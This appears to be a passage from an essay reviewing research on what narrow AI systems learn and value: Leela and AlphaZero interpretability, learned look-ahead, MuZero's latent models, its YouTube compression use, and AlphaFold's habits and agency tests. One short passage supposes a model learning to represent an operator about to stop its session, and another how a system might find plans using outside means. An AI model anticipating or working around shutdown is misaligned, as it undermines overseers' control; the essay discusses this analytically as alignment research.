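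Strong players struggle against Leela even when it gives up a lot of material. In a challenge that Kaufman describes in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), Leela gave up its queen in return for one knight, and titled players competed for a prize by trying to outscore it over 30 fast games. They played more than 400 games at the slower of the permitted speeds, which gave each player three minutes plus a second a move. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best players at fast chess, finished ahead, scoring 20 to 14. Defeating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, and it often steered toward closed positions in which the human could make progress only by giving material back.

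Much of the bots' success comes from human time trouble, and Kaufman expects their results to decline with each extra minute. Leela had little chance in training to learn to run down an opponent's clock, which would have been a case of exploiting something beyond the board. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* believes that the Maia networks, its training opponents, do not receive the players' remaining time as input. If so, these opponents never made more mistakes because they were short of time, and Leela's success in time scrambles is a by-product of setting difficult problems.

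The ordinary engine and the odds versions get the same score for a win, but they behave very differently because they trained against different opponents and their searches make different assumptions about the opponent. Describing the training objective only by the result of the game leaves out both factors, so knowing that an objective is narrow is not enough to predict which disposition training will produce, even within chess. The odds versions learned to exploit a pattern in their opponents' moves, and they can exploit it only by making legal chess moves.

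### Chess concepts inside AlphaZero

A program's play shows what it tends to do, but many internal arrangements could produce the same moves. Some of the earliest work on the inside of a chess network comes from DeepMind's researchers and their collaborators, who had access to AlphaZero itself. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) used linear probing. They recorded a layer's activations, which are the numbers the network computes there, for many positions. They then fitted a weighted sum of those numbers to a human chess concept, such as king safety as scored by Stockfish 8's hand-written formulas. If the sum predicts the concept accurately in new positions, the layer carries that information in a simple form.

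Probes found many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network, although it was trained without human games. The researchers also repeated the analysis on copies saved during training to see what the value output depended on at each stage. Material mattered early, and its weights settled near the textbook values of three pawns for a knight or bishop, five for a rook and nine for a queen. Mobility and king safety became important later. None of these quantities appears in the training objective, but they are useful for predicting who will win. A successful probe shows only that the network contains information about a quantity, not that the network prefers more of it.

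Schut and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that human players had not named. They compared the network's activations for lines of play that AlphaZero's search chose with those for inferior lines it rejected, and solved for a direction that separated the two. They kept a direction only if it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones, and if positions that illustrated it could teach an earlier, weaker copy of the network to choose the right moves. Four leading grandmasters then studied such positions with AlphaZero's moves, and all four did better on new positions of the same kind. The method needs no list of human concepts, but it finds only what distinguishes good chess from worse chess.

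### Looking ahead without a search

A policy network produces its answer in one pass, without a tree search. It might recognise patterns or work out some of the consequences of a move within that pass. Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested this in Leela's policy network with 22,000 puzzles that the network solves but that are difficult for a weaker one. Each puzzle has one winning move and a known best continuation. Leela's transformer keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can test what each square contributes.

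The researchers altered each puzzle slightly, such as by moving one piece so that the winning move no longer worked. They ran the network on both boards and copied the activations for a single square from the altered board into the run on the original. If the network then gave the winning move a lower probability, it had been using information stored at that square. The square where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply, mattered far more than most others. One component of the thirteenth layer passed information from that square back to the landing square of the first move, and cutting that one link did more damage than cutting all the component's other links. A probe could predict the player's second move with 92% accuracy.

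*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work to longer lines. Cruz found traces of the fifth move, counting both sides' moves, and of the seventh in a set of 2,200 longer puzzles. The seventh move was hard to decode, though still easier than in an untrained network, and appears to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead. The same link in the thirteenth layer was important for these later moves too. Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with two promising lines. Disturbing the squares that mattered for one line often led the network to choose the other, as expected if it had been comparing them. How much the network looked ahead depended heavily on the type of position, and in some types the effect almost vanished.

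AlphaZero and Leela compare moves by their consequences most obviously in their hand-written search. These studies show that the network itself can learn a limited version of the same process during training, which removes one reason to think that only the search pursues anything. They do not show which outcomes the network favours once it has looked ahead.

### Forgotten puzzles

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) come closest to answering that in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. They asked whether the network plays the moves that look-ahead finds. Most of their analysis is of the same policy network, run without search.

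The researchers used a technique called the logit lens, which shows what a network would output if it stopped early. The network has 15 layers, and each adds its contribution to what the earlier ones have computed. The researchers switched off the contributions of all layers after a chosen one and passed the result to the part of the network that selects moves. The shortened networks could still play chess, though less well than the full one. In a tournament, the network stopped after the fifth layer rated about 900, after the tenth about 1,050, and after the fourteenth 1,670, while the full network rated 2,268.

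On a set of 10,000 puzzles, the full network solved 88.6%. In some of the others, which the researchers call forgotten puzzles, an intermediate layer found the solution but a later layer replaced it. To study more of them, they applied the filters from the earlier look-ahead work to a larger collection, which gave 8,648 forgotten positions and 23,601 solved ones. They also kept only positions where the full network, given the correct first move, assigned each of the player's remaining moves a probability above 50%. In the forgotten positions, the network could therefore carry out the winning plan but did not start it.

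Most of the forgotten solutions (87.3%) involve a sacrifice, which temporarily leaves the player with less material than at the start. About three-quarters of the correct first moves give check, and about as many are captures. The network chose a quiet move instead in 68.3% of cases. Nearly half of the winning lines end in checkmate, and about half of those take only two moves.

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on such positions and found look-ahead working much as usual, so a failure of look-ahead does not seem to be the explanation. A probe could decode the player's next move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In one mate-in-two puzzle, cutting the single link in the thirteenth layer reduced the probability of the winning move from 5.8% to 1.0%, so look-ahead had been raising that move's probability even though the network did not choose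 it. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the solution remained the top-ranked move until the last processing step.

The researchers next measured what each layer prefers. They took four quantities from Stockfish 8: the safety of the player's own king, the vulnerability of the opponent's king, the threats the player makes and the threats the opponent makes. For a quantity c, a layer's preference is the average change in c over the moves it might play,

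Δc = Σ π(m) · [c(after m) − c(before m)],

where π(m) is the probability the layer gives to move m. If a layer gives 70% to a check that adds 60 points of threat and 30% to a retreat that removes 20, its preference for threats is 0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 20 = 36 points. Early and middle layers favoured attacking the opponent's king and making threats. Later layers gave more weight to protecting their own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

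This shift could accompany the change of move without causing it, so the researchers intervened. Using positions from ordinary games, they calculated which direction in the activations would make the network give more weight to reducing the opponent's threats. They then pushed the activations at one of the last layers the opposite way, by half the length of a typical activation vector. With this push, called steering, the network solved 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. On the set of 10,000, it solved 519 puzzles that it had failed before and failed 129 that it had solved. When the researchers chose the strength of the push using one half of the puzzles and tested it on the other, the solution rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. Random pushes had much less effect.

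The recovery rate by itself somewhat overstates the case. The same steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so it did more than restore earlier answers. Many of the puzzles require a sacrifice, so anything that makes the network bolder tends to raise its score. The researchers did not work out exactly how the last layers suppress the winning move, and they tested steering on only one network. The evidence that caution contributes to the failures is strong, but it does not exclude other causes.

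### A preference the objective did not ask for

Leela's policy learns to imitate its search, as AlphaZero's does, so a cautious policy would fit the training objective if the search also favoured the quiet moves. But when Sandmann and colleagues ran the search used in Leela's training on the forgotten puzzles, it gave an average of 93.1% of its visits to the winning move, and ranked that move first in 99.4% of the puzzles. Training would have pushed the policy firmly towards the sacrifice if such positions had come up, which they probably never did. In 77.5% of cases, the layer before last was closer to the training target than the final output was.

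The quiet moves depart from the objective more clearly than any of Leela's endgame habits, because they go against the objective, while dawdling is only something it doesn't rule out. The preference for quiet moves probably arose because avoiding the opponent's threats is good policy in most games. On puzzles that the network already solved, the final layer also made the search more efficient. Training produced a preference that usually serves the objective, and the network continued to act on that preference in rare positions where it doesn't.

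Even so, saying that Leela wants safety more than victory would overstate the evidence. In 97% of forgotten puzzles, the same network's value output rated the position after the winning move above the position after the move its policy chose. Because the two outputs disagree, there may be no single learned goal to identify. With enough search, the complete program finds the forgotten moves, because the search uses the value output as well as the policy. It needs more search than it would if the policy came from the second-to-last layer.

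All of the preferences that researchers have found in these networks concern chess: material, mobility, threats and king safety. McGrath and colleagues probed for concepts that chess players already use, Schut and colleagues selected directions that separate good lines of play from bad ones, and Sandmann and colleagues described each layer with formulas from another chess program. None of these methods would have detected a preference about anything other than chess, even if a network whose only inputs are chess positions could form one.

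## MuZero: a learned model that keeps only what predicts the score

AlphaZero's programmers supplied the rules of each game. Whenever the search considered a move, a hand-written simulator produced the next position, listed the legal replies and checked whether the game had ended. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, has to learn a substitute for this simulator. Training determines what its model of the world contains, so MuZero is a better test than AlphaZero of what a narrow objective leads a system to represent. This matters for how far a system's motivations reach, because a system can hardly plan to use something its model leaves out.

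### Three functions and three targets

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) describes a model made of three learned functions.

- The representation function h turns recent observations into a latent state, the system's internal summary of its situation: s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ).
- The dynamics function g takes a latent state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next latent state: rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ).
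- The prediction function f estimates a policy and a value from a latent state: pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ).

In Atari games, the observations are the last 32 screen images and the last 32 actions. That comes to about 1.2 million numbers, which h compresses into 9,216.

Training takes a stretch of a recorded game, encodes its starting point with h, and applies g five times using the actions that MuZero really took. At each step it compares three predictions with three targets. The reward target u is the number of points the action earned. The policy target π is the share of simulations that the search gave to each action, as in AlphaZero. The value target z is the final result in board games. In Atari it is the reward over the next ten steps plus the search's estimate of what follows, with each further step counting for slightly less. The loss adds up the errors:

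l = Σₖ [ lʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + lᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + lᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ) ] + c‖θ‖².

Board games give no points along the way, so training on them omits the reward term. No term compares a latent state with the real position or screen. Schrittwieser and colleagues say that MuZero can invent whatever internal rules make its planning most accurate.

MuZero plans with a tree search much like AlphaZero's, but each node in its tree is a latent state. Each simulation follows a line of play to the edge of the tree, applies g once to get a new latent state, and uses f to evaluate it. The program uses the real game only to determine which moves are legal in the current position. Nothing in the tree marks the end of a game, so the search can continue past checkmate. Unlike KataGo's search, MuZero's never receives the true result of a finished game, so it compares only the network's own predictions.

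MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it at Go, and beat the previous best program in 42 of 57 Atari games. It depends heavily on having some reward to predict. In Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must make many correct moves before scoring any points, MuZero scored 0, while human testers scored about 4,750.

Like AlphaZero, MuZero is a method that DeepMind used to train a separate network for each game. Each board game and each Atari game had its own network, so no network had to represent more than one game. Researchers have since tried to train one network on many games. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) describes ScaleZero, a single network for 26 Atari games, and compares it with separately trained specialists. An earlier system in the same family performed much worse when it had to learn many games at once.

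### Value equivalence and the lamp

Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gives a formal account of what a model like this has to get right. For a policy π and a function v that assigns a worth to each state, the Bellman update is

(T v)(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) · v(s′) ].

A Bellman update re-estimates the value of a state s as the immediate reward plus the value of the next state s′, discounted by γ. A model has its own versions of the environment's rewards r and transition probabilities p. It is value equivalent to the environment if it gives the same updates for every policy in a chosen set and every function in another chosen set. Grimm argues that this principle explains the success of MuZero and several earlier systems. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) points out that such models can ignore aspects of the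 environment that are irrelevant to the task.

A very small grid world with three squares in a row, A, B and C, shows how. The player moves left or right, and reaching C earns one point and ends the game. A lamp beside the board is on in half of the games and off in the rest, and it never affects anything. With γ = 0.9, the correct predictions are as follows.

| Square | Lamp | Reward for moving right | Value | Best move |
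|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | off | 0 | 0.9 | right |
| A | on | 0 | 0.9 | right |
| B | off | 1 | 1 | right |
| B | on | 1 | 1 | right |

The two rows for A differ only in the lamp, and so do the two rows for B. A model with one latent state per square can therefore predict every reward, value and move exactly, and adding the lamp could not lower its loss. Merging A with B would raise the loss. If the two squares came up equally often, the best single guess for the reward from moving right would be 0.5, with a squared error of 0.25 every time.

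A model that keeps separate latent states for "lamp on" and "lamp off" also predicts all three targets exactly, so training on those targets doesn't favour dropping the lamp. The penalty on large parameters might favour it slightly, and a network short of capacity would do better to use that capacity for something else. But if some trace of the lamp happens to pass from the input into the latent state, the targets create no pressure to remove it. *Learning Task Informed Abstractions* (2021) describes a method that does create such pressure. It trains one model on the part of the state that determines reward and a second model to capture the rest, with an extra loss that keeps information about reward out of the second. MuZero has no such second model or extra loss.

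If one rule changes, so that C is worth two points when the lamp is on, then square B is worth 2 with the lamp on and 1 with it off. If both cases share a latent state, the model's best prediction is 1.5, so training will give them different latent states. The lamp could also signal something outside the game. If a light on the screen showed that an operator was about to stop the session, and stopping reduced the score, the model would have to represent what the operator was about to do in order to predict the score accurately.

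So whether a narrow objective produces a narrow model also depends on the environment. Training a system to predict a score doesn't encourage it to represent facts that don't affect the score, but doesn't prevent it from doing so either. The training does favour representing any fact that helps to predict the score and is reflected in the input, even if that fact is far removed from the task.

### What researchers have found in the latent states

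In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, De Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) trained MuZero on MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The true state is two numbers, the car's position and speed. The researchers gave the network a latent state of only four numbers, encoded the whole range of true states, and plotted the encoded states in three dimensions.

The network had recovered most of the true state space, although no training target included position or speed. It had also distorted that space according to value, with low-value states on one side of the plot and high-value states on the other. Two states with similar positions and speeds could be far apart if the car needed many moves to get from one to the other. This is roughly what value equivalence predicts. The result doesn't test whether MuZero discards irrelevant information, because both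 position and speed matter for reaching the goal in MountainCar.

De Vries and colleagues also traced one successful run through the latent space twice, once by encoding every real observation with h, and once by encoding only the first and letting g predict the rest. The two paths should have coincided, but they ran through different regions. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible cause in a much simpler setting, where the system is linear and the learner predicts costs instead of rewards. Rotating all the latent states can leave every predicted cost unchanged, so a learner that predicts only one step ahead may use different coordinates before and after the step. Tian, Zhang and colleagues also prove that a method resembling MuZero's finds a near-optimal controller from a limited amount of data.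 The proof assumes that every part of the state eventually affects the cost, so it doesn't cover states that include something irrelevant to the cost, such as a lamp.

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested how far the model's predictions can be trusted. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. For a sequence of h actions, they measured the error

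| Σₖ γᵏ rₖ − Σₖ γᵏ r̂ₖ |, for k = 0 to h − 1,

where rₖ is the real reward at step k and r̂ₖ is the reward the model predicts. When the agents played as usual, the errors were close to zero over short stretches. They grew steadily up to the longest stretches tested, which were ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout. The model had practised predicting exactly that far ahead in training.

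The researchers then ranked every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole (256 for each state), and every sequence of four in the other two games, by how likely the agent was to choose it. In all three games, the less likely a sequence was, the worse the model predicted its rewards. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models saved early in training were also poor at evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for the policies to earn different rewards.

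These errors limited what planning could achieve. In another experiment, He and colleagues replaced the value estimates with random play inside the model, so that the results depended more directly on the model. They also ran some searches without guidance from the learned policy, exploring all actions evenly. Unguided search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout, and in Cart Pole it did far worse than the same search using the real game. Guided search beat the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander but not in Breakout. The policy seems to help partly by keeping the search among actions the model predicts well.

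MuZero's model is therefore narrower than the lamp example suggests. It mostly covers what happens when the agent plays as usual, and omits or distorts much that would affect the score if the agent did something else. A plan to use outside means would almost certainly be unusual, so the model would be least reliable there. A system like this would be more likely to find such a plan by trying it during training than by search.

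The result may hold less strongly for the board games. In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave MuZero up to 100 times as long to search as it had in training, and it still played as well as it would have with AlphaZero's perfect simulator. In Atari, the benefit of searching levelled off at around 100 simulations. They attributed this to a less accurate model.

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero on 9×9 Go, Gomoku, Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong, together with a decoder, a network that redraws the observation from the latent state. The decoder drew recent Go positions accurately. In the Atari games it often lost small moving objects, and the displayed scores tended to blur once g had predicted several steps ahead.

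The blurred score in the decoder's image is weak evidence that MuZero discarded that information, even though the digits on the screen don't affect later play. The decoder also failed to draw the ball in Breakout, where the agent averaged 359 points and must have kept track of the ball somehow. Clear images are not much better evidence of what ordinary MuZero keeps, because training the decoder and the model together rewards latent states that preserve the image.

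For comparison, *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) examined IRIS and DIAMOND, two systems that learn to simulate the whole game, on Breakout and Pong. Simple probes could read object positions and scores from their internal states. None of these studies added an irrelevant object to a game and checked whether an unmodified MuZero dropped it from its learned model, so the lamp example remains a point about the objective that they have not directly tested.

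Recent work gives further reason not to infer an accurate model from a high score. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) proves that MuZero's loss, as normally used, does not always lead to the correct model and value function. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) studied three other systems, including TD-MPC2, on simple physical tasks. Like MuZero, TD-MPC2 learns from rewards and values without reconstructing its observations, and it often did well when its predicted latent states were badly wrong. When the researchers removed the parts that predict reward, value and actions, and planned with the latent predictions alone, the versions that had learned from images did much worse on two of the three tasks. Across 30 tasks, the correlation between reward and the accuracy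 of the latent predictions was −0.11, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Engineers sometimes want a model to represent more than it needs to predict the score, because this can make the system more adaptable. A detail that predicts nothing in the game levels a system has seen may matter in the next one. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021) reports that MuZero did better on unfamiliar levels of Procgen, a set of games with automatically generated levels, when it was also trained to predict other things about its observations. The benefit nearly disappeared with only ten training levels.

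### Compressing video for YouTube

MuZero has also been used outside games. Software that compresses video must decide how heavily to compress each frame, and bits used on one frame are not available for later ones. In *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022) trained a version of MuZero to make this decision in libvpx, a widely used open-source program. The only action this version can take is to choose a whole number from 0 to 255 for each frame, where lower numbers mean better quality and more bits.

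The goal is to make the picture as good as possible without exceeding a target number of bits per second. PSNR measures quality by comparing the compressed picture with the original pixel by pixel. Since some videos are much harder to compress than others, the researchers scored each attempt against the system's past results on the same video with the same target. If its usual result is 38.0 decibels within a target of 512 kilobits per second, a new attempt that reaches 38.2 within the target earns +1. An attempt that uses 520 kilobits per second earns −1 regardless of picture quality.

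The network's inputs are statistics from a first pass over the video (such as the amount of motion in each frame), the quality, size and compression setting of the frames already done, the position and type of the next frame, the length of the video, and the target. It never receives the pictures themselves. Predicting wins and losses was not enough for it to learn how encoding works, so Mandhane and colleagues also trained it to predict the quality and size of the last frame and of the whole video, which are still facts about the encoding. They found these extra predictions crucial.

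On 3,062 five-second clips, the system needed 4.72% fewer bits than libvpx's own method for the same PSNR. A variant also rewarded for using fewer bits saved 6.28%. The basic version exceeded its target in 20% of cases, compared with 64% for libvpx. The system learned to hold back bits early in a video when more complicated scenes were coming. In these tests, it used the policy's top choice for each frame because a tree search would have been too slow.

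The basic system's disposition followed PSNR, the measure used in training. Viewers' impressions affected the reward only through PSNR. When the researchers compared videos by VMAF instead, which is designed to reflect how people perceive quality, the system's saving fell from 4.72% to 0.53%.

DeepMind then used the system on part of YouTube's live traffic, where it cut the number of bits by 4% on average, according to DeepMind's *MuZero's first step from research into the real world* (2022). Google DeepMind's *MuZero, AlphaZero, and AlphaDev* (2023) reports that the company later extended the work to choosing how to group frames and which frames to use as references for others.

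The system's choices affect how fast videos load and how much storage and bandwidth YouTube needs. None of those effects appeared in the inputs that Mandhane and colleagues describe, and none changed the reward, which came entirely from the encoder's measurements. The system's real-world effects therefore created no training pressure for the network to represent the real world. A reward based on how long people kept watching would have created such pressure, because facts about viewers would have helped the network predict it.

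## AlphaFold: superhuman prediction without actions

AlphaFold takes a description of a protein and predicts its shape, and what happens to the prediction afterwards has no effect on the network. It makes no choices like those of MuZero's video encoder, which chose a number for each frame and so limited what it could do with later frames. People often treat AlphaFold's record as evidence about the motivations of superhuman systems, so it matters whether AlphaFold has any motivations.

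### From a sequence to a shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape strongly affects what the protein can do. *How is AI impacting science?* (Nielsen, 2023) explains that biologists can read the order of the amino acids for a few cents, but measuring a single shape routinely takes months. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids.

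AlphaFold's inputs are the protein's own sequence, the sequences of evolutionarily related proteins, and the known shapes of a few similar proteins where these exist (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*). The related sequences help because evolution tends to preserve shapes. If two amino acids sit far apart along the chain but tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded protein.

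The network stores this information in two tables, one for the related sequences and one with an entry for every pair of amino acids. Its 48 blocks, one after another, update both tables. Many of the updates work on triangles of amino acids, because the distances between them have to fit a single three-dimensional shape. If A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 4 from C, then A cannot be more than 9 from C. A final stage starts with every amino acid at the same point, then moves and turns each one separately until they form the protein. The output is a position for every atom except hydrogen, plus a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each amino acid.

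The main term in the training loss is the frame-aligned point error. It compares the predicted and measured shapes from the viewpoint of each amino acid in turn:

L = average over k and i of min(dₖᵢ, m),

where dₖᵢ is the distance between the predicted and the measured position of atom i, after lining up the two shapes at amino acid k, and m is a cap. Suppose that m is 10 ångströms, and that the network gets both halves of a protein right but bends the hinge between them so badly that each half is 30 ångströms out of place when seen from the other. Half of the distances are then close to 0 and the other half count as 10, so the loss is about 5. The same comparison penalises a mirror image of the protein, which a loss based only on distances between atoms would accept.

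Smaller terms in the loss train the network to fill in hidden parts of the related sequences and to predict its own accuracy. All the terms compare its outputs with data about proteins, and none depends on what anyone does with a prediction.

AlphaFold also refines its output by running several times on the same protein and feeding each result back in. To see how the shape develops, Jumper and colleagues trained an extra output stage for each of the network's 48 blocks, which gave 192 intermediate shapes over four passes. For one protein, LmrP, the network found the final shape within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, it rearranged parts of the structure for many layers before settling. All of this happens within the calculation of one answer, though it looks rather like a search.

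Jumper and colleagues also used AlphaFold's predictions as training data. A first network predicted structures for about 356,000 sequences, and they kept the confident predictions. They then trained a new network from scratch, drawing 75% of its examples from these predictions and 25% from measured structures. The first network's outputs therefore influenced the second network, but nobody adjusted the first according to how the second turned out, so training could not have rewarded it for that influence.

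### The record

In 2020 AlphaFold 2 entered CASP14, a blind contest in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Its median error along the protein backbone was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. In the hardest category it scored 87 on a scale that roughly gives the percentage of amino acids in the right place. Nielsen notes that winners in the 2010s had typically scored between 30 and 50.

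"Superhuman" here means better than other teams with their own software, and sometimes better than experiments, since unaided humans don't compete at this task. Nielsen cites a comparison of 904 human proteins in which AlphaFold's predictions were usually more accurate than structures measured by nuclear magnetic resonance, a standard laboratory method.

AlphaFold 3, described in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024), extended the method to complexes of proteins with DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules. Its final stage is now a diffusion model, which learns to recover the true positions of atoms from positions with random noise added. To make a prediction, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. On a standard test of where small molecules attach to proteins, AlphaFold 3 placed about 81% of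 the molecules within 2 ångströms of the measured position, compared with 38% for the best earlier method that also had to find the attachment site.

Other groups' open systems, including Boltz-1 and Chai-1, have since reached similar accuracy. By 2026 researchers were also building related networks to design new proteins, not only predict existing ones. *Fast and Ultra-Capable Protein Design* (2026) describes one called Genie 3. AlphaFold 3 has some weaknesses that are more basic than its accuracy scores suggest. It predicts a fixed shape for molecules that move, and it always predicts the closed form of the protein cereblon, even though cereblon is open when no small molecule is attached.

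### A test for agency

A motivation would have to make some difference to what a system does. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test based on this idea: agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

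Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it intended with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left gets it with probability 0.30. If somebody moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse can learn this, the mouse will start going left.

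The formal test has three steps and separates events, such as the mouse's position, from the rules that connect them, such as how slippery the ice is.

1. Change one rule at a time, in a way the system could learn about, and check whether its way of choosing changes.
2. If it does, cut the affected event off from its further effects. A system that still responds values the event for its own sake. The mouse stops responding to the ice once its position has no bearing on the cheese, so its position was only a means.
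3. Cut the choice off from its own effects. If the response disappears, the system was choosing for the sake of those effects.

A sequence goes into the trained AlphaFold network, a predicted shape comes out, a laboratory acts on the prediction, and a later measurement reveals the error. If the laboratory stopped studying proteins with a promising pocket for a drug and started throwing them away, the network would still produce the same prediction for the same sequence, apart from any random variation between runs, because its parameters are fixed. Changing how somebody scores the error would not change the prediction either. The network therefore fails the first step of the test, which leaves nothing to examine in the other two, and in the test's terms it makes no decisions and values nothing.

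The answer changes if the system under test includes the training process. If the programmers replaced every measured structure in the training data with its mirror image, retraining would produce a network that outputs mirror images, so the predictions respond to a change in the loss. They would still respond if the loss affected nothing else, but not if the loss no longer depended on them. Training and network together therefore count as an agent that values a low training loss. The laboratory's decisions still don't influence this agent's predictions, unless somebody lets those decisions affect the loss.

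If we count the engineers as part of the system, it adapts to much more, but mostly because the engineers adapt. Kenton and colleagues accept that the result of their test depends on where one draws the system's boundary. A thermostat passes only if the system includes its designers, because they would have built it differently for a different heater.

Most trained game-playing networks also fail this strict test, because they would need retraining before their behaviour changed. The complete AlphaZero program does better. If a programmer changed the rules in its simulator so that delivering checkmate lost the game, its search would choose different moves without any retraining, at least where the search reached the end of the game. AlphaFold has no simulator of what its predictions lead to and no input that could describe those consequences.

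### Habits learned from the data

AlphaFold does have dispositions, some of which show up as characteristic errors. Many proteins contain disordered regions, which have no fixed shape. Abramson and colleagues found that AlphaFold 3's diffusion model tended to predict plausible but false compact structures there. They greatly reduced the problem by adding training data from an earlier AlphaFold, which represented disordered regions as long, loose ribbons. AlphaFold 3 still sometimes predicts false structure in these regions, but usually with very low confidence.

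Jumper and colleagues explain that AlphaFold learns to predict the shape most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures. As a result, its predictions can seem to draw on information it doesn't have. It correctly arranged the amino acids around a zinc ion, although it cannot include ions in its output, and it can predict the shape of a protein that folds only around a haem group, even when the haem is missing from its input. The same tendency causes errors when a protein departs from the patterns in the archive.

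In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested this with CDK2, a human enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They altered the 11 amino acids whose side chains touch the ATP and gave the altered sequences to AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. They also ran physical simulations to estimate how often ATP would stay in place.

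| Change to the binding site | Simulated chance that ATP is bound | Predictions of the four networks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | ATP in roughly the right place |
| All 11 replaced with glycine, which has almost no side chain | 42% | ATP in much the same place |
| All 11 replaced with bulky phenylalanine | 0% | Some movement, but two networks keep ATP entirely inside the site |
| All 11 replaced with very dissimilar amino acids | 0% | ATP still in the original site |

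The simulations suggest that ATP would often stay in the glycine case, which makes that result weaker evidence of error. In the last two cases the networks are clearly wrong, and some of their predictions contain overlapping atoms. CDK2 with ATP was in their training data, but three of the four networks made the same mistake with MEK1, a protein that was not in the training data.

Masters and colleagues then tested only AlphaFold 3, applying the three changes to 285 complexes. More than half of the molecules it had originally placed correctly stayed where they were. This was common even when confidence scores were high. Among complexes scoring above 80, between 42% and 52% had the molecule in its original place after the changes, compared with 78% before them.

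The networks are somewhat sensitive to chemistry. As the researchers added methyl groups to a glucose molecule, which made it bulkier and less able to form hydrogen bonds, AlphaFold 3 gradually moved it out of the binding pocket. When they replaced ATP's negatively charged tail with increasingly positive ones, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 eventually moved part of the molecule.

Masters and colleagues suggest that the networks fail because changing 11 amino acids hardly affects the search for related sequences and similar structures, so the networks receive nearly the same supporting information as before. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* (2026) reports a similar problem in predictions of the proteins' own shapes, using 200 proteins with up to 70% of their amino acids changed to disrupt the fold.

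A network that places a molecule where related proteins usually hold it has a stable tendency. This tendency leads to errors in unfamiliar cases, as KataGo's judgement of large groups does. Calling it a preference for keeping ATP in its binding pocket adds nothing, because the network never compares the effects of leaving the ATP there with the effects of moving it.

### Something like an energy function

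Despite these errors, some evidence suggests that AlphaFold has learned something general and hasn't only memorised which shapes go with which families. Nielsen describes a test in which researchers retrained OpenFold, a close open-source copy of AlphaFold, after removing 95% of the broad classes of protein shape from the training data. It still performed about as well as the first AlphaFold, the leading system of 2018.

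Proteins generally fold into shapes with low energy, so a network that had learned to estimate something like energy could judge a shape without information about related proteins. Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, tested whether AlphaFold 2 had learned such a function. They gave it a protein's sequence and a candidate shape, but no related sequences. They also hid the candidate's own amino acids and most of its side chains, so that it would not give away the answer. They scored the candidate by multiplying AlphaFold's two confidence scores by a measure of how closely its output matched the candidate.

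Across 133 proteins, each with thousands of candidate shapes, the rank correlation between this score and the candidates' true quality averaged 0.925. A network built to judge protein shapes reached 0.831, and the energy formula in Rosetta, a long-established modelling program, reached 0.760. AlphaFold could barely predict these proteins' shapes without related sequences or a candidate shape, so it seems able to recognise a good shape that it cannot find. Roney and Ovchinnikov propose that the related sequences bring the network near the right shape, and that its later layers then use the learned function to improve it.

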